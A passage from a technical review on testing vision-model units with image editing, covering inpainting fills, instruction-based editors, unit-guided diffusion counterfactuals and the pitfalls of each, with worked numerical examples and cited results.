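| Fill | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
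| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting removed more of the evidence for the bird than blur or grey did. Noise gave the lowest accuracy, but missingness bias may account for part of that. The classifier's 8.9% accuracy on inpainted images may be due to it recognising the habitat, or to the inpainter painting some of the bird back.

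Patches that covered no part of the object give a more telling comparison for unit tests. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53-by-53-pixel square across 1,000 images. When the square lay outside the object's box, a grey fill changed the probability of the correct class by 0.09 on average and an inpainted fill by 0.04. Some of the change may be a real effect of the background, but the grey square clearly added an effect of its own. Greying out random segments for LIME also produced the bias towards mazes and puzzles that Jain and colleagues found, with 20.5% of the images assigned to three classes. When the segments were inpainted instead, the labels were spread almost evenly.

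### When the inpainter paints the object back

In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a grey patch over part of a freight car cut the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. When the inpainter filled the same region, it completed the freight car, and the probability fell less. This result is defensible for explaining a prediction, because the covered pixels added little to what the rest of the picture already showed, but the edit fails to remove the concept because the freight car is still there.

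Masking the whole object and inpainting the hole replaces the original pixels but does not always remove the concept. If the masked object is a car in a row of parked cars, the most likely content for the hole is another car. An inpainter that samples faithfully from p(region | surroundings) should therefore often paint one, and a better inpainter will paint a more convincing one.

Suppose a car unit outputs 6.0 on the photograph, 5.5 when the fill is a different car and 0.5 when the fill is empty road. If 70% of the fills contain a car, the mean activation is 0.7 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 4.0, and the expected change is −2.0. For the fills without a car, the change is −5.5. The average over all fills depends on both the unit's response to cars and how predictable a car is in that street, so a small average change could mean that the unit ignores cars or that the inpainter kept painting them. Zintgraf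 and colleagues noted the same property of their maps, in which a region scores highly only if it matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from its neighbours.

Rails are an even harder case, because almost any good inpainter will connect them if they enter the hole on one side and leave it on the other.

*Aligned Stable Inpainting* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces unwanted objects in the filled region to three causes. Inpainters are trained to restore whatever was covered by random holes in photographs, including whole objects. Shadows, similar objects nearby and the shape of the mask are also clues to what used to be there. The generator may also rely more on its general knowledge of photographs than on the visible scene.

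Wang and colleagues counted unwanted objects in the inpainted results for a test set of 2,000 images. Human judges found 274 cases with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the prompt "background", 27 with the newer FLUX-Fill, and 5 with a corrected version of FLUX-Fill. A vision-language model found 675, 72 and 50, which ranks the methods in the same order. These figures understate the problem for tests of a vision model's units, because Wang and colleagues count an object as unwanted only if the visible scene does not support it. Another car in a row of parked cars could therefore pass as a success.

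### Fills without the concept

A removal edit needs fills from a narrower distribution, p(region | surroundings, concept absent). We can approximate this by generating many fills, running a detector for the concept, and discarding every fill in which the detector finds it. In the example above, about three fills in ten would survive. This method requires a detector that does not miss cars, and it takes much more computation when the surroundings make the concept nearly certain.

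Another way is to train the inpainter to remove objects. For *OmniPaint*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,300 pairs of real photographs, taken before and after someone physically removed an object. Training on these pairs shows the model what was behind the object, whereas ordinary inpainting training rewards it for putting the object back.

The correction that Wang and colleagues use is less suited to this purpose. It steers the generator towards a blurry estimate from another network. This estimate approximates the average of all plausible fills, so objects that appear in only a few of them mostly disappear. But an object that the scene strongly implies, such as a car in a row of parked cars, remains in the average, and the generator may put it back.

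A classifier can also steer the generator. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) adds a classifier's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest, to each of RePaint's denoising steps. In principle, the same technique could push fills away from a concept. The risk is that the classifier no longer detects the car in the fill but a person can still see it.

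### Shadows, reflections and smoke

An object also changes pixels beyond its own outline. *EffectLearner* (2026), a paper on removing objects from video, lists shadows, reflections, emitted light, distortion through glass, and physical traces such as ripples, dust and smoke. Most segmentation masks leave out these effects. *BeyondMasks* (2026) compared video removal methods and found that most erased the object but often left its shadows, reflections and changes in lighting.

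A leftover shadow can keep a unit active after the object has gone, and it makes the inpainter more likely to paint the object back. Some methods remove a shadow only if the mask includes it. The one described in *Zero-Shot Object Removal via Attention Masking, Latent Anchoring, and Refinement* (2026), for example, ties everything outside the mask to the source image. OmniPaint can adjust content outside the mask because its training pairs show scenes without the object's shadow or reflection. The resulting picture is more believable, but the edit is no longer confined to the masked pixels.

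Whether to remove such traces depends on the hypothesis about the unit. Smoke is a trace of a steam train, so a realistic edit would remove both. But a test of whether the unit responds to the train or to the smoke has to keep the smoke, even though the result shows a plume above empty rails.

### Seams, texture and the outline of the mask

Inpainting in latent space often shifts colours slightly. Nobody would notice this in a fully generated image, but here the inpainted region borders original pixels, so a seam appears along the mask. Wang and colleagues found that the shift grows with every pass through the encoder and decoder, so removing several objects one after another makes it worse. Shrinking a high-resolution mask also gives it a staircase-shaped border, which can show in the result.

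To measure seams, they compared how sharply the pixels change along the mask's border in the edited and true images. Lower scores are better. On their own test set, FLUX-Fill scored 69.4 and the older Stable Diffusion 63.8. On Places2, a large set of scene photographs, FLUX-Fill scored 69.3 and Stable Diffusion 160.7. An inpainter that seldom adds objects may therefore still leave visible seams on some images.

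The fill's texture can also differ from the rest of the image. Yu and colleagues note that inpainters trained to match the missing pixels tend to produce blurry or repetitive patterns in large holes. A unit that responds to fine or regular textures could change its activation because of these patterns, as it might with a blurred fixed fill.

Both faults matter more when the mask follows the object closely, because they then trace its outline, which can reveal the object just as the outline of a black or grey mask can. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that this leak is complete when the mask can be reconstructed from the edited image, for example because the fill colour occurs nowhere else in it. Inpainting reduces the leak only to the extent that the fill blends in. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*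 (2026) still includes a separate test, ROAD, to limit this leak when comparing methods that rank pixels.

The mask's outline can also affect what the inpainter draws. In *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion inpainters often fill a mask with something of the same shape, and sometimes with the removed object itself. During training, they therefore penalised differences between their model's outputs for the original mask, a widened version and a reshaped version. The reshaped mask was either the smallest rectangle enclosing the original or the original joined with a random shape. With an existing inpainter, masking a rectangle also hides the object's outline, but it replaces more of the surroundings.

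### How wide to make the mask

A mask that is too narrow leaves fragments of the object, and the inpainter may complete them. In *GeoRemover* (2025), the inpainter added an extra bottle when the mask covered only part of a bottle, and a slightly wider mask prevented this. Widening the mask too far removes things that should have stayed.

Widening a mask adds proportionally more background when the object is thin. Adding 10 pixels on every side of a 100 by 60 pixel rectangular mask enlarges it from 6,000 to 9,600 pixels, an increase of 60%. A rail 200 pixels long and 4 pixels wide covers 800 pixels, and the same widening brings its mask to 5,280, more than six times the original area. The edit then replaces mostly gravel and sleepers. A drop in activation after such an edit is weak evidence that the unit responds to rails, unless masking a similar strip of gravel elsewhere has little effect.

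Keeping the object and replacing everything else is even harder than removing the object. When Agarwal and Nguyen tried this on bird photographs, the inpainter filled the background with feathers and beaks because only the bird was left visible. An inpainter that removes trains well may therefore be unsuitable for testing whether a train alone is enough to activate the unit.

### How well current tools remove objects

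Yuan and colleagues tested their method on 300 images that each had a matching picture without the object. They compared each result with this picture using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance based on a neural network's features, where lower is better. Their method scored 0.084, compared with 0.092 for LaMa (an older inpainter that does not use diffusion), 0.104 for an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion XL, and 0.149 for BrushNet.

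LaMa's good result may be partly due to how it was measured. *PROVE* (2026) reports that methods that mechanically preserve the background often get better scores, when those scores are based on a reference image, than methods that really erase the object. Running a diffusion model for fewer steps often improved its scores while visibly damaging the picture. A small failure inside the mask can ruin a removal but hardly affect such a score.

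*ClickRemoval* (2026) criticises the common practice of using the original photograph as the reference for scoring. The original still contains the object, so a method can score higher by painting it back in. The paper's own test set of about 5,000 examples uses edited, object-free images as references.

Yu and colleagues proposed a score that needs no reference image. It segments the edited image and penalises any segment that lies entirely within the erased region and differs from the content next to it, because such a segment may be a new object. But the removed object may have been hiding a real one. *PROVE* shows a case in which the true object-free picture revealed a bicycle seat. The score counted the seat as an invented object and rated the correct picture worse than the unedited photograph.

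When testing a unit, checking each edited image for the concept itself is more useful. *Zero-Shot Object Removal via Attention Masking, Latent Anchoring, and Refinement* acknowledges that its scores mainly measure how well the fill matches its surroundings, and suggests using object detectors or vision-language models to check whether the target is still visible.

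## Adding, removing and replacing concepts by written instruction

An instruction-based editor is a generative model that takes an image and a written instruction, such as "replace the steam train with an electric train", and returns the edited image. Unlike an inpainter, it needs no mask, so the object doesn't have to be outlined first. The same model can remove, insert and replace concepts. However, it regenerates the whole image, so the rest of the scene may change too.

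### Training on generated pairs

The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) calls InstructPix2Pix the first model that learned to edit images from human instructions. To train such a model, one needs many examples of an image, an instruction and the correctly edited image, and hardly any existed. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, generated them:

1. They took 700 image captions and wrote an instruction and a new caption for each. For "girl with horse at sunset", the instruction was "change the background to a city", and the new caption added the city.
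2. They trained the language model GPT-3 on these examples and used it to produce over 450,000 more.
3. They used Stable Diffusion to draw a picture for each caption. Two separate runs would give unrelated pictures, so the second run reused some of the first run's attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different parts of the image.
4. The right amount of reuse depends on the edit, since turning a horse into a dragon changes more of the picture than recolouring it. They therefore drew 100 pairs for each pair of captions, with random amounts of reuse, and kept at most four. CLIP, a model that measures how well images and texts match, selected the pairs in which the pictures had changed in the same way as the captions.

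Brooks and colleagues then trained a copy of Stable Diffusion to generate the second picture from the first picture and the instruction. The resulting editor also works on real photographs.

The two pictures in a training pair are similar, but they usually differ in more than the intended change, so the model learned from examples in which other details changed too. This may partly explain why, as Brooks and colleagues report, the model sometimes changes too much of the image or fails to isolate the object named in the instruction.

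### The two guidance scales

At each denoising step, InstructPix2Pix estimates the noise to remove three times: without any input, with the source image I alone, and with both the image and the instruction T. During training, Brooks and colleagues left out the instruction, the image or both in 5% of the examples each, so that the network could handle all three cases. The editor combines the estimates as follows, where ∅ stands for a missing input:

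combined estimate = e(∅, ∅) + s_I × [e(I, ∅) − e(∅, ∅)] + s_T × [e(I, T) − e(I, ∅)]

The first bracket is the difference that the source image makes, and the second is the further difference that the instruction makes. The image scale s_I and the text scale s_T multiply these differences. If both scales are 1, the sum is e(I, T), the ordinary estimate with both inputs. Suppose the three estimates for one value in the latent are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. With s_I = 1.5 and s_T = 7.5, the combined estimate is 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.3 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.4. The instruction contributes 0.75, compared with 0.1 when s_T = 1.

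Raising the image scale keeps the result closer to the source image, especially its layout, but if the scale is too high, a removal edit may leave the concept in place. Raising the text scale makes the edit stronger, but it can alter parts of the scene that the instruction doesn't cover. Brooks and colleagues usually got the best results with an image scale between 1 and 1.5 and a text scale between 5 and 10, and they adjusted both for each picture.

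Adjusting the scales for each picture is risky when testing a unit. A researcher who keeps raising the text scale until the activation falls will eventually get a drop, perhaps because the whole picture has changed. It is safer to choose the scales by looking only at the edited images, and to measure the unit's activation only afterwards.

*Concept Lancet* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines the problem of using a single edit strength for all pictures in editors that work from captions. If the edit is too weak, part of the old concept remains, and if it is too strong, the new concept overwhelms the picture. The right strength varies because the old concept is more prominent in some images than in others. The method therefore writes the editor's internal representation as a weighted sum of concept directions, such as "cat", "grass" and "sitting", plus a remainder. To change a cat into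 a dog, it replaces the "cat" direction with the "dog" direction and keeps the weight. With one older editor, the perceptual distance (LPIPS) between the source and edited images outside the edited region was 0.068, compared with 0.142 when adding a fixed amount of the new concept.

### What newer editors do differently

Newer editors give the network more direct access to the source image. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) converts the source image into tokens and appends them to the tokens of the image being generated. The attention layers can then carry details from any part of the source to any part of the result. Kontext learned from millions of image pairs. Batifol and colleagues note that editors trained on synthetic pairs inherit the faults of the process that made the pairs.

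The training task differs slightly from ordinary denoising. It mixes the correct result x with noise ε in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

mixture = (1 − t) × x + t × ε

The network takes the mixture, the source image and the instruction, and predicts ε − x, the direction from the finished picture to the noise. To edit an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows this direction backwards.

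Batifol and colleagues had people compare Kontext with other image-editing models on 1,026 image-prompt pairs, including 416 local edits, which change one thing and leave its surroundings unchanged. Two versions of Kontext ranked highest on local edits. Kontext's developers built the benchmark and ran the comparison themselves, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

The editor described in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) encodes the source image twice. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, represents what the scene contains, and an autoencoder preserves fine visual detail. The image generator receives both encodings. Zaigrajew and colleagues used a later editor from this family, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, to remove the steam train and other labelled concepts.

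An experiment in *DuET* (2026) shows how much an editor depends on the source image. It used the GEdit benchmark, which scores edit correctness and picture quality separately, each out of 10. The unmodified editor scored 7.91 for correctness and 7.65 for quality. When the source image was withdrawn during generation, leaving only the instruction, quality rose to as much as 8.38, but correctness fell to as low as 0.61 if the image was withdrawn early. A high quality score therefore doesn't show that an edit is correct. An instruction describes only the change, so without the source image the model has little information about the rest of the scene.

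These editors compress the image, as latent inpainters do, and this alters pixels outside the intended change. Batifol and colleagues measured the loss by compressing and decoding 4,096 ImageNet images without editing them. Their autoencoder reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.1 decibels, compared with 25.0 for an older Stable Diffusion autoencoder. These correspond to typical errors of about 7 and 14 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Most units in deep layers probably tolerate such errors, but a unit that responds to fine texture may not. Passing the source image through the same autoencoder before measuring the unit's response removes this difference from the comparison.

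New editors appear quickly, and *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) already compares Qwen-Image-2.1, Seedream 5.0 and Wan2.7-Image-Pro, among others. Limited evidence suggests that the choice between two good editors may matter less than the instructions. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) asked a vision-language model questions about photographs and had it explain its answers. They then edited the feature the explanation cited and scored whether the answer and explanation changed accordingly. Switching from FLUX.1 Kontext Max to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image lowered the average score only from 0.674 to 0.657. Switching the language model that wrote the instructions lowered it to 0.555. However, that language model also judged the answers, so the lower score may reflect stricter judging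 as well as worse instructions.

### Why removal is harder than replacement

Rott Shaham and colleagues found that InstructPix2Pix sometimes failed to make the edits their system requested. They therefore told the system to avoid words such as "remove" and describe replacements, for example "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt" instead of "remove the bowtie". This prevented some but not all of the failures.

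The first instruction mentions only the object to remove, a bowtie, so the editor has to infer what should replace it. The second instruction describes something the editor can draw. Image generators learn mostly from captions that describe what a picture shows, so the word "bowtie" in the first instruction may well make a bowtie more likely to appear, and a high text scale would strengthen this effect.

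InstructPix2Pix's training examples probably add to the problem. In one example that Brooks and colleagues wrote by hand, the instruction "Without the water." changes the caption "painting-of-forest-and-pond" to "painting-of-forest". The new caption doesn't exclude a pond, and many paintings of forests have one. The reused attention weights also make the second picture resemble the first. If the second picture still has a pond and the CLIP filter misses it, the editor is trained to produce a picture containing water in response to that instruction.

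More recent training sets cover removal directly. OmniEdit, which *Both Semantics and Reconstruction Matter* (2025) uses for training, contains 1.2 million pairs and has separate categories for object removal, addition and replacement. This makes a plain removal instruction more reasonable, and Zaigrajew and colleagues used "Remove the [unit's label] from the image" for all their concepts. Their editor still left the concept in place in some pictures and changed unrelated things in others, so they recommend checking the results by hand.

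They also noticed that the edited image sometimes had a different resolution from the original, which could artificially lower the activation. Such a drop is particularly misleading because it looks like confirmation of the label. Resizing the images to match before running the vision model is an easy precaution, although it also changes fine detail slightly.

More detailed instructions seem to help in general. In *DuET*, having a vision-language model rewrite the instructions raised the correctness score from 7.91 to 8.44. Replacing the instructions with descriptions of the finished scene raised correctness from 7.91 to 8.14 and quality from 7.65 to 8.18. These scores are averages over many kinds of edit, so they don't show how much of the gain came from removals.

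### What the substitute adds

Replacement wording makes the edit easier but harder to interpret, because the substitute can affect the unit too. The measured change has two parts:

a(substitute) − a(source) = [a(neither) − a(source)] + [a(substitute) − a(neither)]

Here "neither" is the same scene without the original concept or the substitute. The first bracket is the effect of removing the concept, and the second is the effect of adding the substitute.

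Suppose a unit outputs 6.0 for a man wearing a bowtie and 1.0 for the same man in only a plain shirt. Replacing the bowtie with a necktie gives 4.0, a change of −2.0, because losing the bowtie removes 5.0 and the necktie adds 3.0. Replacing it with a red scarf gives 0.2, a change of −5.8, because the scarf lowers the output by a further 0.8. A researcher would underestimate the bowtie's effect by testing only the necktie and overestimate it by testing only the scarf.

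A plain shirt is a good substitute for a bowtie because it is what one would see without the bowtie. For a train, the equivalent is the empty track and the landscape behind it. An instruction can describe this substitute instead of using the word "remove". When it is unclear what would be behind the object, several unrelated substitutes are safer than one, since they are unlikely to affect the unit in the same way.

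Replacing an object with a similar one tests the label's wording instead, as the electric train did for "steam train". One example edit in Rott Shaham and colleagues' instructions turns a dog into a cat. If the activation falls, the unit distinguishes the two animals in that picture, perhaps by ear shape or muzzle length.

The instruction should also ask for only one change. Ding and colleagues told their language model to describe the new element precisely, to alter only one thing, and to mention what should stay the same. But one of the example answers in their prompt turns a male firefighter into a woman and replaces the fire hose with a cello. If a unit's activation fell after this edit, nobody could tell which change caused it.

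Their instructions also include a negative prompt, which lists things the result should not contain. In one example, the edit replaces a doctor's stethoscope with headphones, and the negative prompt lists "stethoscope", "hospital" and "clinic". This suits a test of whether a model still classifies the man as a doctor, but it would spoil a test of a stethoscope unit, because the editor might also alter the surroundings, and hospital rooms are a cue that co-occurs with stethoscopes.

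### Problems peculiar to insertion

An object to be removed already has a fixed position and size in the image. For an insertion, the editing model determines the new object's position, size, viewing angle and lighting, and which parts are hidden, unless the instruction specifies them. Changing the starting noise can change all of these.

The size of the added object alone can change the result. Suppose a channel has 49 positions, all at 0 before the edit, and a steam train raises every position it covers to 10. A small train covering 4 positions raises the channel's average to 0.8, while a larger one covering 16 raises it to 3.3. The unit detects both trains equally well, but the small one might seem to have almost no effect. The instruction should therefore give a rough size and position, and the researcher should generate several versions. InstructPix2Pix handles spatial instructions poorly,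 so the researcher should also check whether the object appears in the requested position.

An inserted object also covers part of the scene. If the train hides a barn, a fall in activation could come from the missing barn. Luo and colleagues found a related difficulty with their method, which has to exchange one concept for another. To insert a concept, they need one to replace. For example, they make a bicycle "rusty" by replacing the concept "normal" with "rusty".

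The editor may also add things that usually accompany the concept. When Brooks and colleagues added boats to a photograph of a lake, ripples appeared in the water, and when they added a city skyline, its reflection appeared too. These additions make the picture more realistic, but a unit that responds to ripples would seem to respond to boats. A steam train added to a meadow may come with rails and smoke. The additions can also reflect social stereotypes. Brooks and colleagues show that edits to people's professions reflected correlations between profession and gender.

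*Paint by Inpaint* (2024) trains an image editor to add objects by reversing removal. It removes an object from a real photograph by inpainting, then trains the editor to recover the original photograph from the inpainted picture when instructed to add the object. The target therefore shows a real object, with natural lighting, in the place where it was photographed. The surroundings are nearly the same in both pictures, which should discourage the editor from changing them.

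This training likely has side effects for unit tests. If the inpainter removes a train but leaves its rails, the editor learns to add trains to scenes that already have rails and gets little practice adding them to grass. If the inpainter leaves an object's shadow behind, the editor does not have to learn to draw one. An object added to a scene without a shadow already in place may then look pasted on, and the unit could respond to its sharp outline.

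Despite these problems, insertion is useful for showing a concept far from its usual context. Rott Shaham and colleagues' system did this with generated pictures when it compared a neuron's response to a bowtie on a child and on a pet. If a steam train raises a unit's activation in a meadow, a desert and a supermarket car park, rails and stations are unlikely to be the reason, provided the editor did not add them. If the activation does not rise, the result is less clear, because a scene unlike anything in the vision model's training data may disturb earlier layers, and the editor may change the object to fit the scene, for instance by drawing a toy train in a living room.

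### Instructions for testing a steam train unit

Suppose the hypothesis is that a unit responds to steam trains, and the main alternative is that it responds to rails. The removal, replacement and cue edits start from an image of a steam train on rails with smoke above it. The insertion starts from an image of an empty meadow.

| Edit | Instruction | Expected if the unit responds to steam trains | Expected if it responds to rails |
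|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | "Replace the steam train with empty track and the landscape behind it. Keep the rails, smoke, sky and lighting unchanged." | Large drop | Little change, or a rise |
| Replacement by a similar object | "Replace the steam train with a black electric train of the same length in the same position. Keep the rails, smoke and background unchanged." | Clear drop | Little change |
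| Insertion into a neutral scene | "Add a black steam locomotive standing directly on the grass, in the centre, about half as wide as the picture. Keep the grass unbroken around its wheels and the sky clear." | Rise | Little change |
| Change to a co-occurring cue | "Replace the rails and sleepers with short grass. Keep the steam train and its smoke unchanged." | Little change | Large drop |

Removing the train may raise the activation of a rail unit because the train was hiding part of the track. The replacement electric train is black to keep the colour the same. The insertion instruction describes unbroken grass and a clear sky because "without rails or smoke" would name the things that should be absent. To test smoke as well, one can repeat the cue edit with "replace the smoke with clear sky".

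## Letting the unit guide the edit

A written instruction can only test a concept that someone has already thought of. When no clear label fits a unit's top images, researchers can instead take a real photograph and steer a generative model to raise or lower the unit's activation, without naming a concept. The edited image is a unit-guided counterfactual, and whatever appears in it or disappears from it suggests what the unit responds to.

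Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, developed such a method with Stable Diffusion. Their work also shows why words can be a poor starting point. Four units in one ImageNet classifier all responded to water, but each responded strongly only to a particular kind. Pictures generated from the word "water" alone activated some water units only weakly. Using a unit's activation to guide the generator produced pictures that activated the unit more than any of the classifier's training images did.

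### Finding the noise behind a photograph

Editing a photograph this way requires noise that the diffusion model would turn into that photograph. Finding this noise is called inversion. Augustin and colleagues use DDIM, a denoising method that adds no randomness, so the finished picture depends only on the starting noise and the text inputs. Running the steps backwards from the photograph should in principle give the right noise, but running them forwards again often fails to reproduce the photograph.

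Null-text inversion corrects this by adjusting Stable Diffusion's text guidance, which works much like the text scale in InstructPix2Pix. Here C is the caption and ∅ an empty one:

combined estimate = e(C) + w × [e(C) − e(∅)]

The model represents the empty caption as a list of numbers. Null-text inversion keeps the starting noise, the real caption and the network fixed, and adjusts these numbers separately for each step until the steps reproduce the photograph. For example, if e(C) is 0.5 and e(∅) is 0.4 for one value in the latent, and w is 3, the combined estimate is 0.8. If reproducing the photograph requires 0.74, changing the empty caption so that e(∅) becomes 0.42 gives that value.

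### Raising and lowering the activation

DiG-IN edits a photograph in five steps:

1. A vision-language model writes a caption, such as "an image of a koala hanging on a tree".
2. Null-text inversion finds inputs that reproduce the photograph.
3. The generator's attention maps show roughly which parts of the picture depend on the object's name. Five points from these parts go to a segmentation model, which returns a mask of the object.
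4. The generator draws the picture and the vision model computes the unit's activation. Backpropagation then traces the activation back through both networks to find how the starting noise and the text inputs should change to raise it. The method repeats this 20 times, changing the inputs slightly each time.
5. The search starts again from the inverted photograph, this time lowering the activation.

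With only the activation to guide it, the search could replace the whole scene. Augustin and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for changing the object. To raise the unit, the method maximises

score = a(x) − w₁ × ‖S′ ⊙ (z − z₀)‖² − w₂ × ‖S ⊙ (x − x₀)‖²

Here x is the edited image, x₀ is the source image, and z and z₀ are their latents. The masks S (for the image) and S′ (for the latent) are close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by the masks (⊙) keeps only the changes to the object, and the formula sums the squares of those changes. To lower the unit's activation, the formula uses −a(x) instead of a(x).

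Suppose adding sand around a crab raises the activation from 2 to 6 with a penalty of 0.5, while redrawing the crab raises it to 7 with a penalty of 3. Subtracting the penalties gives scores of 5.5 and 4, so the search selects the sand edit.

Something close to this happened in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Singla and Feizi had marked one of its units as relevant to the class "fiddler crab" but driven by the background. Editing a photograph of a fiddler crab to maximise the unit made the sandy background more prominent, and editing it to minimise the unit removed the sand. Maximising or minimising another unit, linked to prairie chickens, added or removed dry grass. In both cases the classifier's confidence in the animal's class changed sharply, even though the animal itself hardly changed.

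The mask limits what the search can find. If a unit responded to both claws and sand, a search that must preserve the crab would mostly show the sand. Augustin and colleagues found a related problem when they made heat maps of which part of each edited picture activated the unit. For four units that Singla and Feizi had marked as responding to the background, 77% to 86% of the heat map lay outside the object. For four units marked as responding to the object, 31% to 50% still did. Augustin and colleagues point out that holding the object fixed pushes the search to activate any unit through the background. Running the search again with the background fixed and the object free would show more of what the unit responds to.

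Lowering the activation can add a visual feature as well as remove one. Augustin and colleagues also edited images along learned feature directions whose values can be negative, and negative values can correspond to a different feature from positive ones. An image edited to minimise the value may then show that other feature.

DiG-IN also includes a user study, but it covered only counterfactuals for class predictions. Thirty volunteers compared DiG-IN with an older diffusion method, DVCE, on 30 randomly chosen examples. They rated 76.0% of DiG-IN's pictures as realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's, and judged that 89.1% of DiG-IN's and 73.8% of DVCE's changed mainly the class object. The study excluded examples where either method failed to reach 0.8 confidence in the target class. The evidence for the unit edits is therefore mainly a set of example pictures and the heat maps for eight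 units.

### Activation without a recognisable concept

A search for edits that raise a unit's activation can succeed without adding anything a person would recognise. For example, a hypothetical unit might multiply each of the 196,608 colour values in a 256-by-256 image by either 0.001 or −0.001 and add up the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, raising the values it multiplies by 0.001 and lowering the others, each by 0.01, would increase the output by 196,608 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 2.0. Hardly anyone would notice the change, which is less than three brightness levels out of 255. Images altered this way are called adversarial examples.

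Augustin and colleagues compared their pictures with those from Singla and Feizi's "feature attack", which also maximises a unit's activation but has no diffusion model to keep the picture realistic. The attack reached higher activations, but its pictures showed mostly artificial patterns and usually lowered the classifier's confidence in the associated class. A picture that activates a unit more strongly therefore doesn't necessarily show the concept more clearly.

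A diffusion model helps because it is trained to produce natural-looking images, and tiny coordinated changes to pixels are hard to produce through it. DiG-IN also averages the result over 16 random crops of the picture, each with a little noise, which should greatly weaken any pattern that works only at exact pixel positions. In an example with a finch, the raw gradient was noisy and not concentrated on the bird, but averaging over crops concentrated it there.

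An edited picture can look realistic and still affect the vision model's output because of a quirk in the model. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that a classifier's output also varies erratically among natural-looking images. To measure this, they trained a second network, starting from different random weights, to imitate the classifier, and counted how many of the edits that changed the original classifier's prediction also changed the copy's. An edit that changes only the original's prediction probably depends on that network's particular weights.

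One experiment tested four diffusion methods on a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of faces. In one version of the dataset, a small copyright tag was added more often to photographs of smiling faces than to others.

| Method | Successful edits that also changed the copy: ordinary photographs | Successful edits that also changed the copy: photographs with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 91.0% | 12.4% |
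| FastDiME | 78.0% | 14.8% |
| ACE | 98.0% | 55.9% |
| SCE | 92.6% | 100.0% |

The results for ordinary photographs do little to predict the failures in the other column. SCE, the researchers' own method, follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, which makes it less likely to stop at a local irregularity. Using a smoothed copy may also give SCE an advantage in a test that uses another copy. Its score on the tagged photographs fell to 63.9% when a vision transformer replaced the convolutional network.

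On a synthetic dataset of grey squares, 96.1% of SCE's successful edits transferred to the copy, compared with 41.4% without the diffusion model. Requiring images to look natural is therefore an important restraint, but not a sufficient one.

Passing the copy test is not enough either, because the same meaningless pattern can fool both networks. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) tested SCE on a classifier for blond hair. SCE scored 96.5% on transfer to a copy, but its edits often covered faces with mask-like shapes and textures. They conclude that their automatic measures cannot distinguish meaningful edits from adversarial ones that transfer.

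### Smaller and more structured changes

Several recent methods confine the search to part of the picture. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) describes a two-pass search. The first pass records which parts of the latent most affect the classifier's score, and the second changes only those parts. In a test on 100 images of zebras and sorrel horses, this masking improved FID, a measure of distance from real images, from 70.1 to 48.6. The edits still changed the classifier's prediction in 99% of cases.

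The same experiment shows that a realism score can mislead. Editing masked pixels directly gave the best FID, 26.8, and changed 95% of predictions, but edits in pixel space had more artefacts and lacked semantic meaning. The FID was probably good because the pictures changed so little, which is also typical of adversarial examples. MaskDiME, by Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), likewise restricts a diffusion model's edits to regions relevant to the decision.

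Another way to restrain the edit is to build named concepts into the generator. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) added a concept bottleneck, a layer that represents the picture partly through attributes such as "smiling" and "young". A user switches one attribute, and the model redraws the relevant region while a mask keeps the rest close to the source image. On photographs of faces, this method changed pixels less on average than an older diffusion method (0.0156 versus 0.0227), but it also succeeded slightly less often (97.9% versus 99.8%).

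This method can only change attributes that someone has listed, so it loses some of the freedom that makes a guided search useful. It also has trouble producing unusual combinations. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women's faces, their model changed the classifier's prediction in 1.3% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the older method. They regard this as respecting the training data, but it is a serious drawback for testing units, because separating cues that usually appear together requires rare combinations, such as a steam train without rails.

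The experiments on SCE, the two-pass search and the concept bottleneck measured only predictions of classes or facial attributes, and MaskDiME also aims to change predictions. None of this shows how well the restraints work when the target is a single unit. The restraints could in principle be adapted, because a unit has a gradient just as a class score does. However, a single unit might be easier to fool than a prediction that depends on many units.

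### Moving along one feature direction

DiDAE, the method that Bender, Kunz and colleagues propose, comes closer to testing units and needs no gradient search. An image encoder such as CLIP represents the photograph as a list of numbers z. A dictionary of learned feature directions then gives a coefficient c for each direction v, which measures how strongly that feature is present. The method changes one coefficient to c′, the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images:

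z′ = z + (c′ − c) × v

A diffusion model trained to turn such lists back into images generates the result. In synthetic images containing several numbers, switching off one direction removed exactly one number and left its neighbours intact.

To find out which directions a classifier uses, the researchers encode each edited image again. They count an edit only if the coefficient rose or fell as intended and the actual classifier changed its prediction. They tested a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats. One direction, which an automatic labelling tool had called "hertfordshire", appeared to change 309 predictions when they calculated its effect without generating an image, but only four of those changes passed the full check. For a direction representing water jets, 92 of 444 changes passed.

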